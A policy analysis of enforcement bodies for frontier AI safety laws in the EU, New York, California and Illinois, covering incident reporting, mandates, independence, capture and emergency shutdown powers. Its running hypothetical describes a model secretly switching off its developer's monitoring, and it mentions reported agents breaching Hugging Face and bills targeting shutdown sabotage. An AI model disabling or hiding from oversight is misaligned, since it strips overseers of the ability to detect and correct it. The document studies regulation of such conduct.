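# Designing public enforcement bodies for frontier AI safety rules: independence, mandate and confidentiality

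## What an enforcement body does and which ones exist

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that puts safety duties on these companies. Though the details differ, the laws broadly require developers to assess whether a model could cause large-scale harm, document how they manage that risk, and report serious incidents to a public authority. All three states define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place the heavier duties only on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the EU, the extra duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a classification based on a model's capability or on a designation by the European Commission.

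Duties like these need an enforcement body, which is a public body that can investigate breaches of a legal duty and impose consequences or ask a court to impose them. Legislators have often split this work among several offices, so following one breach from start to finish helps show who can do what.

### One late report

Suppose that in March 2027 a large frontier developer is using a new model internally to write software. On Monday 1 March its engineers find that, without any test set up to provoke it, the model has been switching off parts of the company's monitoring and hiding this. Nobody is hurt, but the behaviour makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Managers argue for ten days about what they have seen, and the company files a report on Thursday 11 March.

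All three state laws class this as a critical safety incident, which a developer must report, and they define the term in nearly identical words. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception of the developer is the only category that requires no harm.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the state. New York's RAISE Act, in the State Senate's amended text, gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also allows 72 hours. California's *Artificial intelligence models* (SB 53, 2025) allows 15 days from discovery.

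Enforcement from here on consists of five jobs: receiving information, investigating, deciding, sanctioning, and defending the decision in court.

In New York, the incident report goes to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from internal use. The RAISE Act does not require the company to say when anyone there first learned of the incident, although the reporting deadline runs from that date, so DIGIT may well be unable to tell from the report alone that it is late. Companies that file nothing are harder to catch, because DIGIT then depends on other people to come forward. Members of the public can file reports, but employees would usually know more, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends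 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the act lacks the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53. The state's attorney general did, however, issue an alert in September 2026 urging workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity at AI companies, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

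To show that the report was late, an investigator has to find out who knew what on 1 March. A compliance guide in the National Law Review advises developers to record when relevant facts became known, who assessed the event and when they made reporting decisions. An investigator would want those records and interviews with the engineers, but a company with something to hide won't volunteer them, so the enforcement body needs the power to compel both. The RAISE Act doesn't give DIGIT the power to inspect premises, demand documents or question staff. DIGIT can write rules, and the act mentions information after an incident as something those rules might cover, so it could require developers to send a follow-up report, though this would still be the company's own account. Investigation is left to the attorney general, and DIGIT only has to "consider" passing a report on to that office. In Illinois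 the developer must send its report directly to the attorney general, which removes one point at which a case can stall.

Next, somebody has to decide whether the company broke the law. The company will probably argue that it had only some puzzling log files on 1 March and did not form a reasonable belief until 9 March, so its report on 11 March was on time. It may also argue that the behaviour did not show materially increased catastrophic risk, so it never had to report. The dispute over dates depends on ordinary evidence, but judging the risk requires people who understand models. In the EU, the Commission decides such questions itself. In New York, the attorney general decides only whether to sue, and a judge decides whether there was a breach. The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, so if the attorney general drops the case, nobody else can bring one under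 the act.

If the attorney general wins, the court can order a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The act originally allowed $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut both, according to Morrison Foerster. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue, so the penalty alone is unlikely to deter anyone, though the publicity of a lawsuit might. Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. If the company in the example had earned $400 million the year before, it would still have broken the law, but the attorney general could not have sought a penalty under the act.

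The last job is defending the decision when the developer challenges it. The developer can contest the facts, the reading of the statute, or the law itself. The RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused an alleged harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that California's law has no such clause. This argument would not excuse a late report, but it could matter a good deal in a case about actual damage. To defend its decision, the body needs a clean record of the investigation and lawyers who can explain it to a judge. A body that expects to lose in court will probably settle for too little or not bring the case, so weakness here also undermines the earlier jobs.

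### Evaluating a model is a different job

An enforcement body determines whether a company did what the law required. None of its five jobs consists of testing a model, which evaluators do to find out what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. A developer can release a model with alarming capabilities and still comply with the RAISE Act, since the act mostly requires disclosure and adherence to the developer's own published framework. A developer can also violate the act by missing the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident that turns out to be minor.

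Evaluation and enforcement also require different relationships with the developer. Evaluators often depend on developers for early access to a model, help with the tooling, and sometimes a version with the safeguards off. Developers may cooperate less with someone who can fine them for the results. Enforcement also requires stronger evidence, because an enforcement body has to establish a breach well enough for a court, whereas an evaluator can usefully publish an estimate with wide error bars.

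New York has separated evaluation from enforcement. The governor launched a New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. The Paypers reported that the centre will evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. Two national bodies also evaluate models but have no enforcement powers, so they cannot fine developers. CAISSI, known until recently as CAISI, is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, and the UK AI Security Institute does similar work inside the British government.

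Enforcement can still depend on testing. If the developer in the example denies that its model's behaviour raised catastrophic risk, the attorney general will need someone to test the model, and the results will become evidence. An enforcement body without its own evaluators has to borrow them or rely on the developer's tests.

### The existing bodies

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes it as having sole authority over those rules. The act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency and its decisions are the Commission's. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to AP, the office can interview company staff during an investigation, and the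 Commission can fine a developer or cut off its access to the EU market. The Commission also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Article 55 of the act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the office without undue delay, but sets no fixed number of hours. Article 101, as adopted in 2024, caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, and many governments have been slow to set them up. Marcelin found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of 27 countries.

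DIGIT administers New York's RAISE Act. It runs the registration portal for large frontier developers, receives incident reports and quarterly summaries of risk from models in internal use, and must publish an annual report from January 2028. It has broad power to make rules but little power of its own to punish. After notice and a hearing, it can penalize a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one. It can also recover unpaid fees. The disclosure statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so DIGIT cannot use this penalty against a developer that reports an incident late. DIGIT is also very new. The governor announced its first full-time hire, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

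On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit sits in her office's Economic Justice Division and will also cover subjects other than frontier safety. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) lists chatbot safety, data security, intimate images and synthetic performers in advertising among them. With so many statutes to enforce, cases about chatbots and children may crowd out frontier safety disputes, such as one over when an engineer read a log file. The RAISE Act names only the attorney general and does not mention ASSET, so a later attorney general could presumably reorganise or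 close the unit without asking the legislature.

California created no new body to enforce SB 53. Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office must review the reports, and either it or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The attorney general enforces the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports but does not enforce the act, so it is not an enforcement body under the definition above.

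Illinois also relies on existing offices, but has them work more closely together. Incident reports go both to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general, and both must review them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028, so in the first year the two offices will have little to work with beyond incident reports. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, the act sets civil penalties and creates no private right of action. That leaves enforcement to the state, and the attorney general is the most likely plaintiff.

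| Place | Who receives incident reports | Who investigates | Who sanctions | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office, without undue delay | AI Office | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; loss of market access | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| New York | DIGIT, within 72 hours | Attorney general, through ASSET | A court, when the attorney general sues; DIGIT for disclosure-statement failures | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation (large developers only); $1,000 a day from DIGIT | 1 January 2027 |
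| California | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Attorney general | A court, when the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| Illinois | Emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | Probably the attorney general | Probably a court, when the attorney general sues | Civil penalties, amount unconfirmed | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
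| US federal government (CAISSI) | No enforcement role | No enforcement role | Nobody | None | Not applicable |
| United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) | No enforcement role | No enforcement role | Nobody | None | Not applicable |

The maximum penalties in the table differ widely. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the point at which the American laws class it as "large", the EU ceiling is roughly fifteen times New York's for a first violation. At $20 billion, it is about six hundred times New York's. The American deadlines are much more definite, however, and a breach of "72 hours" is easier to prove than a breach of "without undue delay".

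### Independence and capture

An enforcement body may not use the powers it has. If DIGIT reads the late report and never sends it to the attorney general, outsiders can't tell why. Its staff may have judged, sensibly, that the incident was minor and the delay honest. The governor's office may have asked them to leave an important employer alone. Or the staff may have worked with the company for so long that they now see the matter as the company does.

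Interference by the governor's office would be a failure of independence, which can be formal or actual. Formal independence is legal protection from outside direction, such as a fixed term for the head of the body or a ban on instructions from ministers. Actual independence is how far the body decides without outside direction in practice. DIGIT has little formal independence because the act places it under the superintendent of financial services, with no fixed term for its head and no ban on instructions. It might still act quite freely if successive governors leave it alone. Conversely, a head with a secure term can go along with the government out of loyalty or in the hope of another post. The AI Office also faces pressure over trade. AP noted that recent EU antitrust fines on American technology companies had irked President Trump, and commissioners deciding on a fine for an American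 AI developer also have to consider the trade relationship with the United States.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. A small office that gets nearly all its technical knowledge from a handful of companies, and whose staff may hope to work for them later, can be captured without bribery or anyone intending it. Independence from government does not prevent capture and could make it worse, because ministers who cannot interfere with a body also cannot correct it. Designers have to guard against both capture and political interference, and some protections against one increase exposure to the other.

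Anyone designing or judging such a body has to settle roughly eight questions. Their order matters somewhat, because the early choices narrow the later ones.

1. Whose interest the body serves, and what the law lets it do.
2. What legal form it takes, and how much of the checking it leaves to private assessors.
3. Who appoints and dismisses its head, and whether the government may give it instructions.
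4. Who controls its staff, pay and budget.
5. Who may take a developer to court, and who may appeal.
6. How it protects company secrets without hiding its own work from the public.
7. How it handles national-security findings, and what part intelligence agencies play.
8. How anyone can tell whether the design works.

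## Writing the mandate: whose interest the body serves and what it may do

A body's mandate is the set of purposes, duties and powers that the law gives it. The purposes matter most where officials have a choice. When DIGIT receives the late report from March 2027, its staff have to "consider" passing it to the attorney general, but the RAISE Act doesn't specify what they should take into account. They might think about the danger to the public, the cost to the company, their own workload, or how the governor's office would react. A legislature that wants only some of these to count has to write that into the law.

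### What a public-interest duty changes

English dairy farmers went to court over a very similar choice in *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968). They complained that the national milk board underpaid them, and asked the minister to refer the complaint to a committee of investigation. The statute allowed him to do so but didn't require it, and he refused, partly because a finding for the farmers would have put him under pressure to act. The House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the purposes of the act, which did not include sparing him political trouble. He then referred the complaint, and the committee sided with the farmers, but he declined to follow its advice.

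The judges could measure the refusal against the purpose of the act. Officials could also use that purpose to work out in advance which reasons they could safely rely on, which probably matters more often, since few refusals reach a court. But it could not make the minister do what the farmers wanted, as the outcome showed.

American courts are more reluctant to question a decision not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court presumed that judges cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce unless the statute gives guidelines for using the enforcement power. Careful drafting of the statute therefore matters more in the United States.

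A duty owed to the public also stops a body from treating the industry's prosperity as a goal in itself. Officials may still consider costs, and they shouldn't order a $50 million fix where a $1 million one would protect people equally well. But they must not leave a danger in place because removing it would disrupt a product launch.

A mandate to serve the "public interest" constrains an enforcement body very little. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, has worked under that standard since 1934, and commissioners with opposite policies on media ownership have all relied on it. An AI regulator could use it to justify almost any policy, including approving everything quickly so that the public gets new medicines sooner. A useful clause names the harm, for instance "to protect the public from death, serious injury and large-scale damage caused by frontier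 models".

### One purpose or several

A body whose only purpose is safety is the easiest to judge, because its officials can't excuse a weak decision by citing another goal. But they may demand too much, since they are blamed for accidents and not for delays to useful products.

Legislators often respond by adding innovation or growth as a second purpose, which makes it important to rank the purposes. In 2023 the UK Parliament told its financial regulators to support growth and international competitiveness, but only as far as this is compatible with their main objectives. A regulator there cannot lawfully sacrifice consumer protection for growth. If a statute lists safety and innovation without ranking them, the law doesn't tell officials which should prevail when the two conflict, and the choice is left to whoever is in charge at the time.

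The EU comes close to the unranked version. Article 1 of the AI Act combines promoting the uptake of AI, protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. The EU treaties require the Commission to promote the general interest of the Union, but that can be read almost as broadly as "public interest". Officials in the AI Office who may have to withdraw a model from the market also work alongside units that support AI research and help European companies adopt the technology.

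The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, defines a very large developer's safeguards as acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $200 billion in anticipated benefits and an expected catastrophic loss of $150 billion would pass, while a minor model with $1 billion in benefits and $2 billion in expected losses would fail. The most capable models therefore get the largest allowance for risk. The definition also doesn't limit whose benefits count, so a developer's profits could offset a danger to people who never use the product. The bill gives the job to the Commerce Department, which has had a statutory duty to foster and promote American commerce for more than a century.

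The attorneys general of New York, California and Illinois are elected, sue in the name of the people of their state, and have no duty to help the AI industry grow. Each decides what the public interest is, and the main check on that judgment is the next election. An elected attorney general is probably harder to capture than a small specialist office. But elected lawyers have reason to prefer cases that voters notice, which makes it even more likely that chatbot cases will crowd out frontier safety.

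The purpose clause matters more when the developer's duties are less specific. It hardly affects how officials apply a 72-hour deadline, but it affects almost everything about how they apply a duty to keep risk "adequately" low. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments start with broad principles under close supervision and move towards detailed rules as safety practices mature. It assumes that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. This approach gives officials the most discretion in the early years, when they know the least, so the legislature should get the purpose clause right at the start. A safety purpose with a subordinate duty to avoid needless burdens looks like the best choice, since it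 answers the complaint about excessive caution while keeping safety ahead of growth when the two conflict.

### A duty to act or a choice

Statutes use "shall" to impose a duty and "may" to give discretion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge shall review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from the public. The US attorney general may then sue. A private assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then order a halt, but the bill never requires the Secretary to impose a restriction. If the Secretary does order a halt, the Secretary must rescind the order once the developer has met its conditions.

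A duty to punish every breach would be a poor remedy. It would tie up a small staff with minor breaches, such as a report filed less than an hour after a 72-hour deadline, and officials can often avoid such a duty by not making the finding that triggers it. In December 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency emailed the White House its conclusion that greenhouse gases endangered the public. That finding would have triggered a duty to regulate the gases, but The New York Times later reported that White House officials refused to open the email.

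A duty to decide is harder to evade and costs less. The law could give the body 30 days from each incident report to decide whether to investigate, and require a written reason that the legislature or an auditor can inspect. DIGIT's duty to "consider" a referral sets no deadline and requires no written reason. Under this rule, DIGIT could still drop the late report, but someone would have to sign a written explanation.

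### When one body promoted and policed the same industry

Nuclear power provides the oldest example. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private nuclear power and to license reactors for safety. At hearings that began in 1972, several of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted emergency cooling systems would work as planned, and critics accused the agency's managers of suppressing such doubts. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and assigned safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to a separate agency.

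After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, the commission that President Carter appointed to investigate found that the NRC had kept some of the old promotional outlook despite the split. Separation can also weaken over time. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

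Japan kept its main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, inside the industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent investigation commission. It reported in 2012 that the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. The agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity to the plant. It also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but gave no specific instruction to fix it. The commission partly blamed the agency's place in the ministry.

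However, one of the most damaging episodes involved the Nuclear Safety Commission, which sat outside the industry ministry. The commission had told operators that they needn't plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. The ministry's promotional role therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed for drilling, collected billions of dollars a year from the leases, and regulated the rigs' safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The national commission on the spill concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that revenue had come to dominate the agency's work, and that it lacked the engineering knowledge to oversee deepwater drilling. The agency's rules did not require the pressure test that the rig's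 crew misread hours before the blowout. The Interior Secretary began splitting the agency into three within a month of the explosion.

Canada came close to repeating the arrangement for AI. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have let the industry minister name a senior official in the minister's department as AI and Data Commissioner, to help administer and enforce the law. The minister was also responsible for promoting Canadian AI companies. The bill's drafting is a useful warning, but there is no evidence of how the arrangement would have worked, because the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.

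These cases don't establish that dual mandates cause disasters. Investigators examined these agencies because something had gone wrong, and nobody counted the dual-purpose bodies that went decades without a catastrophe. Each disaster also had other causes. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and had the same regulator, but its owner had built it on higher ground, and it shut down safely. Single-purpose bodies can fail too. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties in 1996, and the agency still certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019.

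The investigations do document, from internal records and testimony, how the damage happens. Officials put off dealing with a known hazard when fixing it would have cost an industry they were supposed to help. Since separation is fairly cheap, that is enough reason to separate the jobs of helping an industry and regulating its safety, but not enough to justify relying on separation alone.

### The late report under two mandates

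Suppose two enforcement bodies with the same staff and powers each receive the late report on 11 March. The Safety Office exists only to protect the public from catastrophic harm. The Safety and Growth Office must also promote the state's AI industry, and its statute doesn't rank the two duties.

Staff in both offices guess there is a 10 per cent chance that the delay points to a wider failure in the company's monitoring. Catching such a failure now would avoid harm that they value at $20 million, so a full investigation is worth about $2 million on average. The investigation would cost the office $200,000 in staff time. The company protests that it would also have to postpone a launch because of the investigation, at a cost of $5 million.

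The Safety Office compares $2 million with $200,000 and opens an investigation, while the Safety and Growth Office compares $2 million with $5.2 million and closes the file. Both have followed their statutes. The Safety and Growth Office may lawfully close a file because the company is a major employer. If the Safety Office did so for that reason, a court could find the reason improper, provided that somebody had the right to bring the case.

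The Safety and Growth Office's economic case for not investigating depends on two estimates of unequal quality. The $5 million comes from a company with detailed accounts and a motive to exaggerate, and the 10 per cent comes from an official who has read a short description of the incident. If both are right, everyone together is $3.2 million better off without the investigation. At 30 per cent, the investigation would be worth $6 million and both offices should open it. Only an investigation can establish whether the figure is 10 or 30, so a body that gives full weight to the industry's costs at the outset will tend to close the cases it understands least.

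The gap narrows if officials can take a smaller first step, such as asking for the monitoring logs. That might cost the company $50,000 and cause no delay, so even the Safety and Growth Office should do it.

### The powers a mandate needs

The EU AI Act gives the Commission powers that start small and escalate in sequence (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The late report is again the example, this time with a developer that sells its models in Europe.

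Article 91 lets the Commission require developers to hand over the documentation they must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. DIGIT has no comparable power. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. In this case the Commission would ask for the logs, the internal messages from 1 to 11 March, and the company's own analysis of the model's behaviour.

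If the documents don't settle the question, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The office could use such an evaluation to check whether the model still switches off its monitoring. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The office can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. In competition cases, the Commission can enter and search a company's premises, but Articles 91 to 93 do not give it that power, so the office depends on the developer to hand over a complete record.

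Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, an arrangement that Christoph compares to settlements in EU competition law. Settling this way can save years of litigation, but it also suits an office that wants to avoid conflict, so someone needs to check later that the company kept its commitments.

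Article 101, as adopted in 2024, sets the same maximum fine for refusing information or access as for breaching the main duties, 3 per cent of turnover. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for refusals. Under a lower maximum, a developer hiding a breach could save money by refusing to answer.

A mandate needs all of these steps. For instance, if a body can impose fines but not order a correction, a dangerous model may keep running even after the fine is paid.

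### Stopping a model in an emergency

None of the three state laws creates an emergency power to halt a model. That may change, as California's government recommended stronger standards and oversight in November 2026, and Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists emergency shutdowns among the proposals. Senate negotiators want a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two House bills set out such a power in detail but give it to different departments.

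Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, without advance notice if the danger left no time for it. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for about four and a half months on one set of facts before having to make a fresh finding to renew the order.

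The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The power applies only after a "covered incident", which includes unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. Sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control also count, with no minimum harm. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

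| | Who decides | What triggers the power | How long an order lasts | Maximum penalty for defying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | A measure is "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed limit | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
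| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | No fixed limit | $20 million a day |

The Homeland Security trigger is both too late and too broad. If tests showed that a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, the Secretary couldn't act until somebody misused it, and perhaps not even then. The trigger is too broad because "loss of control" covers any system that, outside testing, pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. On a literal reading, that could include a coding assistant that deletes the wrong files. The bill does require the response to be proportionate, which should prevent the most unreasonable uses.

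The bill may also not cover internal models. The model in the late report hid its actions from monitoring, which is on the list, but the developer had not yet offered it to customers, and the bill covers systems that a company makes available to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt about the breach that prompted the bill, in which agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. That incident began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use.

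Neither bill is close to becoming law in its present form. The kill switch bill was still in committee in late November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The original would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

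#### Speed and political control

A single cabinet secretary can act within hours. The Commission will usually be slower, because 27 commissioners share responsibility for its decisions and Article 94 gives developers a right to be heard, which normally takes at least ten working days. In urgent cases the Commission can act before hearing the developer, but the AI Act contains no separate emergency procedure for general-purpose models, so officials would have to improvise during an emergency.

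The Secretary could act quickly, but the decision would rest with one politician who answers to the president. A Secretary could halt the model of a company that had annoyed the White House, or leave a favoured company's model running. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to consult the department's AI security chief but not to obtain that official's agreement. It limits misuse somewhat by requiring the Secretary to notify Congress within three days and barring a second provisional order on the same facts. But except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one.

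The federal government has already stopped models without a dedicated emergency power. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News, reports that export controls led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, in the Swedish business outlet Dagens PS, attributes the restrictions on one of them, Mythos, to worries about its cyber capabilities. Without a new emergency power, then, the government may keep relying on a trade law that Congress wrote for another purpose. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a rival country, could probably still use export controls.

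Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that goes further in limiting the executive. As The News describes it, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other official could do so. Judges can grant urgent orders quickly, but they need evidence, and the department may have little in the first hours of an emergency. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so its preference for a stricter requirement is unsurprising, but that doesn't make the requirement wrong.

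A sensible compromise would let one official stop a model for a short time, perhaps ten days, and require a judge or an independent board to agree to anything longer. This would allow a fast response and limit the damage from a politically motivated order. It would not help when a secretary refuses to act, which the nuclear and oil cases suggest is at least as likely as a politically motivated order. To address such refusals, the law could require the secretary to publish an answer, with secret details removed, within a few days whenever a licensed assessor refers an imminent danger.

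The procedure also has to work in practice. Bureau of AI points out that a legislature can authorise a shutdown in a sentence, but that it is harder to ensure someone knows what evidence triggers it and has tested the procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address this by requiring companies to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut systems down. Officials would check compliance by audit or inspection, but the Act would not require a rehearsal.

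### Which risks should come first

A broad mandate leaves officials to decide what to prioritize, and people in the EU already disagree about what that should be. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist putting all its enforcement effort into cybersecurity and loss of control. She doesn't want headlines about the export restrictions on Mythos and the Hugging Face breach to steer enforcement. The dispute is sharp because the Commission's AI Office is small. One researcher estimates that about 35 of its 145 staff supervise the most powerful models.

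The case for concentrating on those two risks is that they could cause enormous, irreversible harm and few other authorities can examine a frontier model for them, whereas data protection and consumer authorities already deal with some of the other harms. Cyberattacks and loss of control are also no longer hypothetical after the summer of 2026.

The law supports Lazaro Cabrera's position, however. The AI Act defines systemic risk to include serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Every signatory to the EU's code of practice for these models must assess the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and of harmful manipulation, as well as those of cyber offence and loss of control. Last year's incidents are also an unreliable guide to next year's. Small breaches would probably not give warning of a biological attack, so an office that set its priorities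 from the news would address that risk last.

American legislators have mostly settled the question in the statute. The FRONTIER Act covers only mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and only when they arise in certain ways, such as through weapons assistance or escape from control. This keeps officials from regulating chatbot manners, but it also keeps them from responding to a serious harm that nobody listed. The EU's wider mandate lets officials respond to such harms, but it requires them to set priorities more firmly. With 35 people, the AI Office could reasonably reserve model evaluations under Article 92, which are labor-intensive, for the risks that could kill many people, including biological ones. It could cover the rest through routine information requests under Article 91, which take far less staff time. If it published that division of effort each year, critics such as Lazaro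 Cabrera could see which risks it had left out.

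## Choosing the legal form and the role of private assessors

About 35 people in the Commission's digital directorate supervise the most powerful models for the EU. Their place within the Commission determines whose approval they need to open a case and how easily a later Commission can reorganise them. A legislature that wants a different arrangement can choose among five main legal forms. It can also leave some of the checking to private assessors, which changes how large a public body it needs.

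| Legal form | AI example | Older example | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry or the European Commission | AI Office; DIGIT | Japan's former nuclear agency | The minister, superintendent or commissioners |
| Separate authority under a single head | Proposed US Department of Artificial Intelligence | US Environmental Protection Agency | The head |
| Multi-member commission | None of the bodies described so far | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A majority of the members |
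| Attorney general's unit | ASSET | State consumer protection units | The attorney general, then a court |
| Industry-funded body under public supervision | The standards body that Google DeepMind's chief executive proposed in July 2026 | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers | The body itself, subject to review by a public regulator |

### Inside a department or outside it

Putting the body inside an existing department is the quickest option, because the department already has lawyers, secure computers and a payroll. A minister also answers to the legislature for what the body does. The AI Office benefits greatly from being part of the Commission, which can make decisions that bind companies in 27 countries and has long experience of fining technology companies.

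The drawback is that the minister's other goals can influence the unit's cases, as happened in the nuclear and oil agencies, though how serious this is depends on the department. New York put DIGIT in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and whose staff are used to examining unwilling companies. That department has a statutory aim of helping the state's financial industry grow, but AI developers aren't part of that industry. By contrast, the Commission's digital directorate and the US Commerce Department are both supposed to help the companies that an AI unit would police. DIGIT is therefore probably in a more suitable department than the AI Office, although the AI Office has far stronger powers.

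The European Parliament has twice asked for a body more separate from the Commission. In 2017 it asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. In its 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act, it proposed an AI Office that would be an independent body with its own legal personality, mainly to coordinate national authorities. The final act kept the name but made the office part of the Commission.

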